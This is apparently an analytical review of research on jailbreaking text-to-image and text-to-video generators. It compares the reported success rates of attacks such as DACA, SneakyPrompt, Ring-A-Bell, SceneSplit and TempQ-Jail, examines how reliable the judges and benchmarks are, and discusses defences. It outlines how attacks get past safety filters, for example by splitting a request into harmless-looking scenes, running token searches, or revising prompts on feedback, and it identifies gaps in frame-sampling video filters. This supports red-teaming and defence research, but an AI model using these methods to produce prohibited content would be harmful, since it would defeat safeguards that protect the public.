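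The two single-surrogate versions performed less symmetrically than Li and colleagues imply when they call them mirror images. The version guided by a language model passed the mismatched filter 66% of the time, compared with 10.67% for the version guided by a classifier. Against ShieldGemma, the language-model version also had a higher ASR-4 than the full attack on all three generators and with both judges, even though fewer of its prompts passed the filter. The second surrogate adds little to the average success rate and mostly protects against a wrong guess about the filter.

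### Two judges on one commercial service

Li and colleagues also tested the six attacks on GPT-image-2, whose safeguards they didn't know. They don't say how many prompts were in their sample, but the percentages imply there were 45. The smallest percentage above zero is 2.22%, or one in 45, and all 30 reported rates, counting both pass and success rates, are whole multiples of 1/45. Ninety prompts would also fit, but only if all 30 counts happened to be even. The next table assumes 45 prompts and converts the percentages into numbers of prompts, with four images per prompt for the success counts.

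| Attack | Passed | Successful, judged by MHSC | Successful, judged by Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 42 | 1 | 6 |
| PGJ | 35 | 9 | 10 |
| SneakyPrompt | 37 | 5 | 15 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 45 | 6 | 15 |
| U3-Attack | 37 | 8 | 16 |
| FGD-Jail | 42 | 12 | 18 |

SneakyPrompt's ASR-4 is 11.11% according to MHSC and 33.33% according to Q16. The choice of judge also changes which family leads. PGJ, an LLM-based attack, does best among the earlier attacks with MHSC, but all three earlier search-based attacks are well ahead of it with Q16. Both rankings are uncertain because they are based on few prompts. A rate of 33% measured on 45 prompts has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

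FGD-Jail succeeded most often with both judges, but its lead was smaller when the attacker could request more images. With one image per prompt and MHSC as the judge, it succeeded on 10 prompts and the next best attack on 4. With four images per prompt, the counts were 12 and 9. An attacker can usually request another image, so the smaller lead is probably more realistic.

Between 78% and 100% of the altered prompts passed, but the comparison doesn't include the original prompts, so it doesn't show how many of them would have passed without changes.

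### How often the judges are wrong

*JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark presented at ICCV 2025, measured the errors of several image classifiers on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless AI-generated images. Five annotators independently labelled each image. The majority vote determined the label, and the annotators discussed any image without a majority.

| Classifier | Harmful images recognised | Harmless images wrongly flagged |
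|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector (apparently MHSC) | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

Suppose an attack produces prohibited images for exactly 20% of its prompts, with one image each. If these error rates applied, the expected measurement with Q16 would be

$$0.20\times0.410+0.80\times0.064\approx13\%.$$

The success rate would be about 14% with the Multihead Detector and just under 20% with GPT-4o, so studies that use different judges can report different success rates for the same images.

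False alarms add up under ASR-4. If the errors were independent, a prompt that produced four harmless images would count as a success 23% of the time with Q16 and 16% of the time with the Multihead Detector. These rates seem too high for the GPT-image-2 test, where 42 of DACA's prompts passed. False alarms alone should have given it about ten successes with Q16, but it had only six. The errors were probably rarer on those images or tended to fall on the same prompts. Even so, false alarms could account for a good part of the difference between SneakyPrompt's five successes and its 15.

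A judge's errors also depend on the subject. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used Q16 as an output filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with two images per prompt. The filter reduced the share of prompts that yielded a bloody image from 67.6% to 18.0%, but for explicit pornography the share fell only from 97.6% to 83.4%. Q16 evidently misses many sexual images, and four-fifths of the prompts in the FGD-Jail comparison were sexual.

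A classifier that is weak as a filter can still make attacks look successful when it serves as the judge. In the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* test, Q16 had to catch every prohibited image to stop a prompt. If each explicit prompt gave two such images and Q16 caught each one independently with probability $d$, then $1-d^2=0.834/0.976$, so $d$ is about 0.38. As the judge for an ASR-4 score, Q16 would need to flag only one of four images. It would do so for $1-(1-0.38)^4$, or about 85%, of the prompts that produced four prohibited images, even though it missed most of the images.

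### A task for which neither attack was built

Recent generators can draw long passages of readable text, so a picture can be harmful because of what is written in it. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven of these generators, from Google, OpenAI, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The requests came from two collections written to test language models, AdvBench (50 requests) and MaliciousInstruct (100). Unlike the FGD-Jail comparison, this one included the direct request. The table gives average success rates over the seven generators, calculated from the published results.

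| Method | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| DACA | 32.9% | 27.9% |
| SneakyPrompt | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| ETCH, the team's own attack | 62.6% | 68.6% |

DACA and SneakyPrompt barely improve on asking directly. On AdvBench, a three-point advantage means fewer than two extra successes per generator. The two attacks also perform so similarly that the result favours neither family.

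However, the result is weak evidence against either attack in its usual role. DACA breaks a scene into visible parts, and written instructions have hardly any. SneakyPrompt replaces suspect words and measures how well the image matches the request overall, which is a poor measure of whether the text in the image is legible or complete. Ying and colleagues give a similar explanation. They adapted both attacks to the new task, so a poor adaptation could also have lowered the results.

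The evidence that the judge, GPT-4o, is reliable is stronger here than in most of the attack papers. Its verdicts matched the consensus of three volunteers 92.5% of the time. A judge trained on visibly offensive scenes would have been unsuitable, because the pictures look harmless apart from the words in them. For the same reason, Q16 and MHSC did little to stop the attack when the team used them as output filters.

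For a current service, the direct requests are perhaps the most useful row in the table. About a quarter of them succeeded with no attack. If the table left out that row, a 30% success rate would look like a serious jailbreak.

### Benchmarks with human labels

*JailbreakDiffBench* also compares five attacks, all developed by other teams. The test used seven generators and 400 prompts on subjects including nudity, violence, hate and disinformation. GPT-4o-mini filtered the prompts, and the Multihead Detector filtered the outputs. GPT-4o judged which images were harmful, and annotators then checked those images. The figures below are averages over the generators.

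| Attack | Family | Passed both filters | Harmful according to GPT-4o | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Search-based | 7.71% | 7.71% | 7.46% |
| DACA | LLM-based | 55.68% | 6.39% | 6.11% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Search-based | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.57% |
| PGJ | LLM-based | 50.93% | 3.96% | 3.54% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Search-based | 0.64% | 0.64% | 0.25% |

SneakyPrompt had the highest human-verified success rate on five generators, and DACA had the highest on two. DACA led by a single prompt on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. No attack exceeded 8.25% on any generator.

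The gap between passing and succeeding is even larger than in the FGD-Jail comparison. Both LLM-based attacks pass more than half the time, but only about one in nine of DACA's passing prompts and one in 13 of PGJ's yield a harmful image. Prompts from the search-based attacks rarely pass, but all that do count as harmful.

For all three search-based attacks, the share that passed equals the share GPT-4o judged harmful on each of the seven generators. An exact match in all 21 cases is surprising, because an output filter normally removes the most obviously harmful images and lets some harmless ones through. The team may have counted passes differently for these attacks. The success rates would still be valid, but the conversion rates are less certain.

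Human checking removed at most two of the 400 prompts for any combination of attack and generator, although the discussion in *JailbreakDiffBench* describes disagreement as frequent. The paper counts a success only if GPT-4o and the annotators both label the image harmful, so the check could lower the scores but could not add harmful images that GPT-4o missed. The success formula also omits any test of whether the image matches the request, although the paper's definition of a jailbreak requires a match.

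These rates are probably so low largely because the prompt filter is strict. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini caught 98.5% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts, but it also flagged 13.8% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. A provider that used the same filter at this level of protection would get many complaints.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* instead uses human labels to guide an automated judge. It collects 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, with each category checked by hand, and keeps only prompts that produced the intended content on two generators. People also noted what made each picture objectionable. A small multimodal model checks new images for that feature, and it classified 91.8% of images correctly.

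The team tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several filters. They published the results as charts that include the unaltered prompts, and described the ranking in words. MMA-Diffusion did well across many categories against a keyword list but was the worst of the five against a text classifier. LLM-based attacks did well against the classifier, especially the metaphor-based attack, which several of the same researchers had developed. Changing only the filter therefore reversed the order of the families. Every attack succeeded more often against image filters.

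### First in one test, last in another

The next table lists the best and worst of the earlier attacks in several tests, leaving out each team's new attack.

| Test | Best earlier attack | Worst earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: DistilBert-NSFW, SD 1.5, MHSC | PGJ (28.67%) | MMA-Diffusion (2.67%) |
| Li and colleagues: ShieldGemma, SD 1.5, MHSC | MMA-Diffusion (30.67%) | SneakyPrompt (7.33%) |
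| Li and colleagues: GPT-image-2, MHSC | PGJ (20.00%) | DACA (2.22%) |
| Li and colleagues: GPT-image-2, Q16 | U3-Attack (35.56%) | DACA (13.33%) |
| *JailbreakDiffBench*: SD 1.5, human-verified | DACA (8.00%) | Ring-A-Bell (0%) |
| *JailbreakDiffBench*: FLUX.1-dev, human-verified | SneakyPrompt (8.00%) | Ring-A-Bell (0.50%) |
| Yang and colleagues: violent prompts | MMA-Diffusion (58.8%) | DACA (14.8%) |

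MMA-Diffusion, DACA and SneakyPrompt each appear in both columns. Mustafa and colleagues also rank MMA-Diffusion among the strongest attacks in their comparison, and attribute this to its use of optimisation. Taken alone, that result and the one from Yang and colleagues suggest that search is better, but the results on the DistilBert-NSFW pipelines suggest the reverse.

The filter explains much of this. MMA-Diffusion's rank depends mainly on whether its strings get through, and a text classifier tends to stop them where a keyword list does not. This pattern doesn't always hold. In the tests of MIND and CRACK, MMA-Diffusion did better against a text classifier than DACA did. Those tests used a different classifier from DistilBert-NSFW, and text classifiers can be trained on quite different examples.

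The ranking of attacks also depends on the target model. *JANUS* reports that, of three earlier attacks, MMA-Diffusion had the lowest bypass rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo but the highest on DALL·E 3, at 11.95%, compared with 8.21% for SneakyPrompt and 7.05% for PGJ.

Prompt sets differ in how much prohibited content they request. *JailbreakDiffBench* relabelled I2P, which the MIND and CRACK tests drew on, and classified 36.3% of its prompts as harmless or irrelevant. The share labelled as being about nudity or sex fell from 17.7% to 2.6%. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that only 32.0% of images generated from I2P prompts were prohibited, compared with 74.1% for its own prompts. An attack on a harmless prompt will fail if it preserves the prompt's meaning and succeed if it drifts towards more explicit content.

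The mix of subjects may also explain why PGJ's results vary. About half of its prompts that passed ShieldGemma produced a prohibited image on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with about one in nine of those that passed the filters in *JailbreakDiffBench*. PGJ's visual substitutions suit nudity better than disinformation or hate. *JailbreakDiffBench* also used an output filter, which may also have lowered its figure.

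An attack has an advantage when its own developers test it against others, even if they treat the others honestly. Li and colleagues chose several of FGD-Jail's settings in a small trial on prompts not used in the test, but ran the earlier attacks mostly with their original settings. SneakyPrompt also had no feedback from the target's filters, so its result is a poor estimate of what an attacker with query access could achieve.

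In each comparison by Li, Ying and Yang and their colleagues, the team's own attack has the highest average success rate. This isn't proof of bias, since new attacks should normally improve on old ones. But the best results for both families come from people with a reason to look for the conditions in which their method works.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

*CIPHER* (2026) also describes the problem that earlier studies used different datasets, models, filters, judges and metrics. Its framework, PixJail, reproduces published attacks under a single protocol. This removes accidental differences between papers, but someone still has to choose the protocol's conditions, and the results above suggest which choices matter most.

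- **Prompts:** Every attack should start from the same requests, checked by people and reported by subject. The unaltered requests should go through the same pipeline, so that readers can see what the attack adds.
- **Safeguards:** The attacks should face the same filters on the same generator. One filter is not enough, since changing it can reverse the ranking. The judge should be a different model from the output filter.
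- **Access and attempts:** All attacks should have the same limit on queries to the target and the same number of images per prompt. SneakyPrompt needs a test with feedback as well as one without it, because the two measure different threats.
- **Preparation:** If one team may tune its settings or train a model, the others should have a similar budget. LLM-based attacks should use the same language model where their design allows it.
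- **Judging:** The researchers should publish the judge's error rates for each subject. People should check a sample of the images it calls harmless as well as those it flags.

The test also needs enough prompts. To distinguish a true success rate of 15% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, researchers would need about 900 prompts per attack if each attack had its own set. Using the same prompts for every attack can reduce that number, but 45 or even 150 prompts will often be too few to rank attacks this close together.

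## How the comparison changes for video generators

Researchers have rarely compared search-based and LLM-based attacks directly on video generators. Most attacks designed for video combine the two approaches, using a language model to write prompts and a score, search or ranking to select among them. One team tested two image attacks on video generators, a token search (Ring-A-Bell) and a language-model rewriter (DACA). The rewriter did better, but neither clearly improved on sending the request unchanged.

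### What video adds

A video can be harmful even if none of its frames is. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pickpocket who approaches a pedestrian, touches the person's clothing and walks away. Each moment looks ordinary, but the sequence shows a theft. A classifier that examines frames one at a time can't detect the theft.

*Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical output filter as one that samples frames from the finished video, runs an image classifier on each and blocks the video if any frame is classified as harmful. Sampling can miss short events. If a filter takes one frame per second, a prohibited scene lasting 0.3 seconds has about a 30% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. Taking more frames reduces the risk of missing it but gives the classifier more chances to flag a harmless video. With ten frames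 and a 1% false alarm rate per frame, the filter would block $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 9.6%, of harmless videos if its errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would probably be lower.

Some video generators also produce sound, so OpenAI screened the audio transcripts of Sora 2. Most of the automated judges in the attack papers, however, examine only sampled frames. They would miss prohibited speech over harmless pictures, so the published success rates barely reflect it.

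A reference image adds another way to split up a request. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) contains 392 pairs of a starting picture and a text prompt, with the pictures meant to be harmless on their own. For example, a picture of two political candidates and a request to make them embrace could produce a misleading video. The team tested one text guardrail and one image guardrail. Neither was sufficient alone, with a failure rate of 80% across seven of the ten categories.

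### The price of a query

Feedback from a video generator is slow. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5.54 attempts and 323 seconds per request on Google's Veo 2, or about 58 seconds per attempt. At that speed, a request that reached SneakyPrompt's default limit of 60 queries would take nearly an hour, and 200 such requests run one after another would take eight days. Many services also charge for each video.

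Attacking a video generator takes longer only when the search queries the target. Ring-A-Bell's 3,000 steps run on a text encoder, so they take no longer for a video than for a picture. If each step required generating a video, one request would take about two days.

### T2V-OptJail: a search whose candidates come from a language model

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *T2V-OptJail*, treat the attack as a discrete optimisation problem, a search over separate texts instead of continuously adjustable numbers. They describe it as a token-level search, but GPT-4o rewrites the prompt in each round, which makes it a combined attack. The search tries to minimise

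$$L(P^*)=\lambda F(P^*)+\gamma\,(1-J)+\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(P,P^*)\big)+\beta\,\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(P,C)\big).$$

$P$ is the original request and $P^*$ is the candidate. $F$ is 1 if the safeguards block the candidate and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the share of frames whose CLIP similarity to the original request exceeds a threshold. $C$ is a caption that a separate model writes for the finished video, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of two texts. The weights are $\lambda=3$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=2$.

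Suppose a candidate prompt passes, 60% of its video's frames match, and the similarity to the request is 0.8 for its text and 0.7 for the caption. Its loss is $0+0.4+0.2+0.6=1.2$. A blocked candidate produces no video, so its loss is 3 for the block plus 1 for the missing frames, before the similarity terms are added. A passing candidate's loss can't exceed 4 unless a similarity is negative, so the weights rank practically every passing prompt ahead of every blocked one.

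The losses give much poorer guidance among blocked prompts. They differ mainly by how close each prompt's text is to the original, so the prompt most like the one the filter has already rejected gets the lowest loss. To partly correct this, the attack writes five slight variants of each candidate and averages all six losses, so a candidate whose variants sometimes pass scores better than one whose variants never do. As printed, however, the selection formula gives a candidate and its variants the same average, so it can compare these groups but can't choose a prompt within one.

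Twenty rounds of six prompts could require 120 videos per request, or about two hours at the speed Lee and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest using a local model in place of the target.

The attack was tested on 700 requests from T2VSafetyBench, a benchmark of unsafe requests for video generators. It combines prompts from real users, prompts written by GPT-4, and prompts from adapted image attacks, including Ring-A-Bell. Descriptions of its size range from 4,400 prompts in 12 categories to 5,151 in 14, presumably because there are several versions. The table gives the ASR as judged by GPT-4o before the slash and by people after it.

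| Generator | Benchmark prompts | DACA | T2V-OptJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pika 1.5 | 47.7% / 50.6% | 14.6% / 15.9% | 55.9% / 57.6% |
| Luma 1.0 | 32.9% / 37.9% | 10.3% / 11.1% | 43.0% / 46.7% |
| Kling 1.0 | 29.3% / 26.7% | 7.3% / 6.1% | 37.9% / 36.1% |
| Open-Sora 1.1 | 55.7% / 58.7% | 22.3% / 24.0% | 67.1% / 68.7% |

*T2V-OptJail* (NeurIPS 2025) reports improvements of 11.4% and 10.0% in its abstract. These are percentage points, and they apply only to Open-Sora, an open model to which the team had added its own filters. On the three commercial services, the gain over the benchmark prompts was 7.0 to 10.1 points.

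On Pika, Luma and Open-Sora, about half of the gain disappeared without the variants, so the rest of the attack also helps, with perhaps a sixth of the videos. Scores from the two kinds of judge never differ by more than five points in the table. This gives some confidence in the averages, although the judges could still disagree about individual videos.

### Later attacks on text-to-video generators

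The later attacks make more use of time, or try to spend fewer queries:

- SceneSplit, by Lee and colleagues, spreads a request over several scenes that look harmless separately and revises them after failures.
- SPARK, first called VEIL, combines harmless-looking descriptions, including mentions of sound and style, that together suggest the prohibited scene.
- TFM, from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, describes only the beginning and end of a clip and leaves the generator to fill in the middle.
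- BSB, by Peng and colleagues, also relies on the generator to connect two harmless moments, but it searches for them mostly in text and checks only a few candidates as videos.
- TempQ-Jail, by Fang and colleagues, prepares 40 prompts for each request and ranks them before sending any to the target.

Language models write most of these prompts, and all the attacks except TFM add some form of selection. SceneSplit and TFM use GPT-4o, and BSB uses GPT-5.2. These models have their own safeguards, but refusals evidently did not prevent the experiments.

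| Attack | Targets | Judge | Most videos per request | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneSplit | Luma Ray2, Hailuo T2V-01-Director, Veo 2, Kling 1.0, Sora 2 | GPT-4o | 15 | 68.6–84.1% |
| VEIL | Pixverse V5, Hailuo 02, Kling 2.1, Seedance 1.0 | GPT-4o | – | 44–48% |
| TFM | The same four as VEIL | GPT-4o | 1 | 45–60% |
| BSB | Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Seedance, Kling 1.0 | GPT-5 | 9 | 60.4–69.6% |
| TempQ-Jail | CogVideoX-5B with a prompt filter | The researchers | 10 | 79.7% |

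The VEIL figures come from the tests by Chen and colleagues, whose team includes VEIL's first author.

SceneSplit's average success rates across 11 safety categories, with 20 requests in each, were 68.6% on Sora 2, 78.2% on Veo 2 and 84.1% on Hailuo. OpenAI's schedule for shutting down Sora 2 ended in September 2026. Later papers test Veo 3.1 and Hailuo 02, so the Veo 2 and Hailuo figures also describe older models and safeguards. Success rates varied widely between categories. On Sora 2, the attack succeeded for 95% of the violent requests and 10% of the pornographic ones.

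These rates also depend on the number of attempts. On Veo 2, the benchmark prompts succeeded 33.1% of the time and a single SceneSplit prompt 42.7%. The rate rose to 60.9% with up to five attempts and 78.2% with up to 15. More attempts alone don't explain the increase, because the rate reached only 46.4% when Lee and colleagues made up to five new versions without using feedback to revise them. If each of five attempts had an independent 42.7% chance of success, the rate would have been about 94%, so some requests evidently fail almost every time unless the attack uses feedback to revise the prompt.

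Peng and colleagues later measured SceneSplit's success rate on Sora 2 at 52.3%, well below the 68.6% reported by its developers, Lee and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Peng and colleagues tested three categories that the earlier study left out, including public figures and copyright, and SceneSplit did poorly on all three. Over the 11 shared categories, its average in the later test was 61.1%. The remaining 7.5 points could reflect the different requests, the judge or changes in Sora's safeguards.

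BSB's main advantage is supposed to be that it needs few video queries, with an average of 2.46 on Veo 3.1. The attack may generate up to nine videos per request, and about 30% of requests failed. If each failure had used all nine, the average would have been at least 3.4. The published figure may cover only successful requests, or many searches may have run out of candidates early.

### RunawayEvil: learning which strategy to use

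RunawayEvil attacks generators that take a reference picture as well as text. A reinforcement-learning agent examines the picture and picks a strategy from a list. A multimodal language model turns that strategy into a video prompt and an instruction for editing the picture, and an image editor makes the change. The attack stores its successes, and during training a language model periodically uses them to add new strategies to the list.

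The agent learns from the reward

$$R=R_{\text{step}}-\lambda_1\big(K_v+K_e\big)-\lambda_2 D+E\,R_{\text{success}}.$$

$R_{\text{step}}$ is a small penalty for each attempt. $K_v$ and $K_e$ measure how much the video prompt and the editing instruction overlap with a list of harmful keywords, and $D$ measures the visible change to the picture. $E$ is 1 if an evaluator labels the video unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the large bonus $R_{\text{success}}$ applies only to videos labeled unsafe.

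The agent can only choose strategies from the list, and it learns through reinforcement learning which ones suit which pictures. The language model can add a strategy that nobody has tried, and the agent then has to learn its value. An attack that used only the language model could generate new strategies but would not have learned which ones to prefer.

Wang and colleagues report that RunawayEvil outperformed existing methods by 58.5% to 79% on COCO2017, a collection of everyday photographs. The result is weak evidence about guarded services because the targets, Open-Sora 2.0 and CogVideoX, are open models, although Wang and colleagues call them commercial. As with FLIRT, part of the success may come from mistakes by the evaluator that guides the attack.

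### Image attacks moved to video

None of the five text-to-video papers above uses SneakyPrompt as a baseline, but DACA appears in four of them. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the families because they ran both DACA and Ring-A-Bell on the same 700 requests. They also removed prompts that earlier attacks had altered, so their first column measures what a direct request achieves.

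| Service | Direct request | Ring-A-Bell | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse V5 | 28% | 15% | 29% |
| Hailuo 02 | 33% | 28% | 31% |
| Kling 2.1 | 35% | 24% | 33% |
| Seedance 1.0 | 34% | 15% | 27% |

DACA beat Ring-A-Bell on all four services, by 3 to 14 points. But neither improved much on the direct request. Ring-A-Bell never beat it, and DACA beat it only on Pixverse, by one point.

The order is different for pornography, on which researchers often test Ring-A-Bell. Ring-A-Bell succeeded for 28% to 42% of these requests across the four services, compared with 12% to 34% for DACA. It matched DACA on Pixverse and beat it on the other three. With only 50 requests per subject, small differences could be due to chance, but the gap on Hailuo was 28 percentage points. Ring-A-Bell seems to work when the request has one strong visual concept and to fail when the harm lies in an action or a claim.

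The DACA figures are somewhat uncertain because Chen and colleagues cite two different works as the attack's source, though their description fits the attack by Deng and Chen. In the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, DACA succeeded much less often than the benchmark's own prompts. On Veo 3.1, for example, it succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for the benchmark prompts. Some benchmark prompts may already have contained an attack, which would put DACA at a disadvantage in the comparison.

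Ma and colleagues tested Ring-A-Bell on three open models that animate a starting picture. GPT-4o scored how unsafe each video was, and a separate model scored how well it followed the prompt, which was the team's measure of quality. Higher scores mean the video was more unsafe or followed the prompt better, respectively.

| Subject and model | Unsafety, original | Unsafety, Ring-A-Bell | Quality, original | Quality, Ring-A-Bell |
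|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, I2VGen-XL | 37.2 | 31.3 | 51.9 | 46.9 |
| Self-harm, CogVideoX | 70.8 | 40.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| Self-harm, Open-Sora-Plan | 36.4 | 34.4 | 65.6 | 60.0 |
| Misinformation, I2VGen-XL | 9.2 | 12.0 | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| Misinformation, CogVideoX | 30.6 | 15.9 | 53.8 | 28.8 |
| Misinformation, Open-Sora-Plan | 20.6 | 13.6 | 51.3 | 40.0 |

In five of the six cases, the attack lowered both scores, so it usually made the video less harmful. However, it helped more of the self-harm prompts get past a text guardrail, which flagged 35% of the originals and 13% of the altered versions.

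This may be due more to the generators than to token searches. Ma and colleagues also translated the original prompts into Chinese, which lowered the self-harm score on CogVideoX even further, from 70.8 to 32.0. They conclude that current models have trouble extracting the full meaning of altered text. If so, a generator that understands text better might be easier to attack with unusual wording, and these results would not apply to it.

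### Seven attacks with ten tries each

Fang and colleagues tested seven attacks on CogVideoX-5B, with GPT-4o-mini as a prompt filter, and limited each attack to ten queries per request. An attempt counted as a success if it produced a prohibited video that matched the original request. Under a stricter rule, the prohibited event also had to last long enough.

| Attack | ASR within 5 tries | ASR within 10 tries | Strict success within 10 tries |
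|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 55.4% | 72.9% | 61.4% |
| T2V-OptJail | 57.1% | 77.1% | 57.1% |
| SceneSplit | 18.3% | 35.7% | 24.3% |
| SPARK | 18.6% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| TFM | 19.1% | 27.1% | 20.0% |
| BSB | 34.3% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| TempQ-Jail | 63.7% | 79.7% | 65.4% |

DACA came last in the tests by Liu and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, but here it easily beats four of the newer attacks. If the ten tries were independent, a 12% chance of success per try would be enough to produce its 72.9%. That is in line with DACA's single-try rates elsewhere, which were mostly between 7% and 33%. The results for attacks designed for video changed more. On the same assumption, SceneSplit would need only about a 4% chance per try to produce its result here, although its developers measured 42.7% for a single prompt on Veo 2.

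The length of the clips probably explains much of this. Fang and colleagues generated 17 frames at about eight per second, or two seconds of video. SceneSplit, TFM and BSB all rely on events that develop over time, and two seconds leaves little time for that. Chen and colleagues used five-second videos in their tests. The requirement to match the original request may also hurt attacks that describe it indirectly. Fang and colleagues fixed each attack's order of prompts, which may have removed some of the feedback that SceneSplit and BSB normally use.

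The ranking also depends on the definition of success. T2V-OptJail scores four points higher than DACA under the ordinary rule but four points lower under the strict one. T2V-OptJail's objective counts how many frames resemble the request but doesn't require those frames to be consecutive.

TempQ-Jail's own lead is small. Four points on 70 requests amount to about three requests. The paper also reports the best values for two measures of efficiency, but these contain the same information. One is the average strict success rate $A$ over limits of one to ten queries, and the other is the average position $Q$ of the first success, which counts a failed request as 11. They are related by

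$$Q=11-10A,$$

so TempQ-Jail's $A=0.469$ necessarily gives $Q\approx6.3$.

TempQ-Jail ranks its prompts with a model trained on the outcomes of 450 earlier queries. It saves about 0.44 queries per request compared with the best rival, so it would take roughly 1,000 requests to offset the training queries. Jiayang Liu, the first author of *T2V-OptJail*, also co-wrote *TempQ-Jail* and *Between Safe Boundaries* (BSB). The overlap didn't obviously favour his earlier work, since BSB did much worse in the TempQ-Jail comparison than in its own paper.

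### Defending a sequence

Prompt filters still seem useful against meaningless token strings. Chen and colleagues classify Pixverse and Seedance as filtering both the prompt and the video, and Hailuo and Kling as filtering only the video. Ring-A-Bell reached 15% on each of the first two services, compared with 28% and 24% on the other two. DACA's results hardly differed between the pairs. The services may differ in many other ways, but this pattern is what one would expect if prompt filters catch meaningless text more easily than fluent text.

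How well a filter detects SceneSplit prompts depends on how much of the prompt it examines at once. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to score harmfulness. For violence, the original requests averaged 0.35, the complete altered prompts 0.22, and the individual scenes 0.04. For pornography, the averages were 0.79, 0.52 and 0.25. A filter that checked scenes separately would therefore lose most of the signal. Reading the whole prompt recovers some of it, except for discrimination, where the complete prompts averaged only 0.03.

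The remaining protection has to come from checking the video. Fang and colleagues describe T2VShield, a defence that cleans up the prompt before generation and then checks the video for risks. The target in their experiment had only a prompt filter, so TempQ-Jail's success rate doesn't measure how well it would do against a system that also checks the video.

Limiting repeated attempts should help too, because the success of SceneSplit and TempQ-Jail rises steeply with the number of tries. But a provider that counts only blocked requests would miss most failed attacks. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the filter blocked none of TFM's prompts, and 84% of TFM's queries and 72.7% of DACA's produced harmless videos. An attacker who keeps getting harmless videos may look to the provider like an ordinary customer trying to improve a clip.
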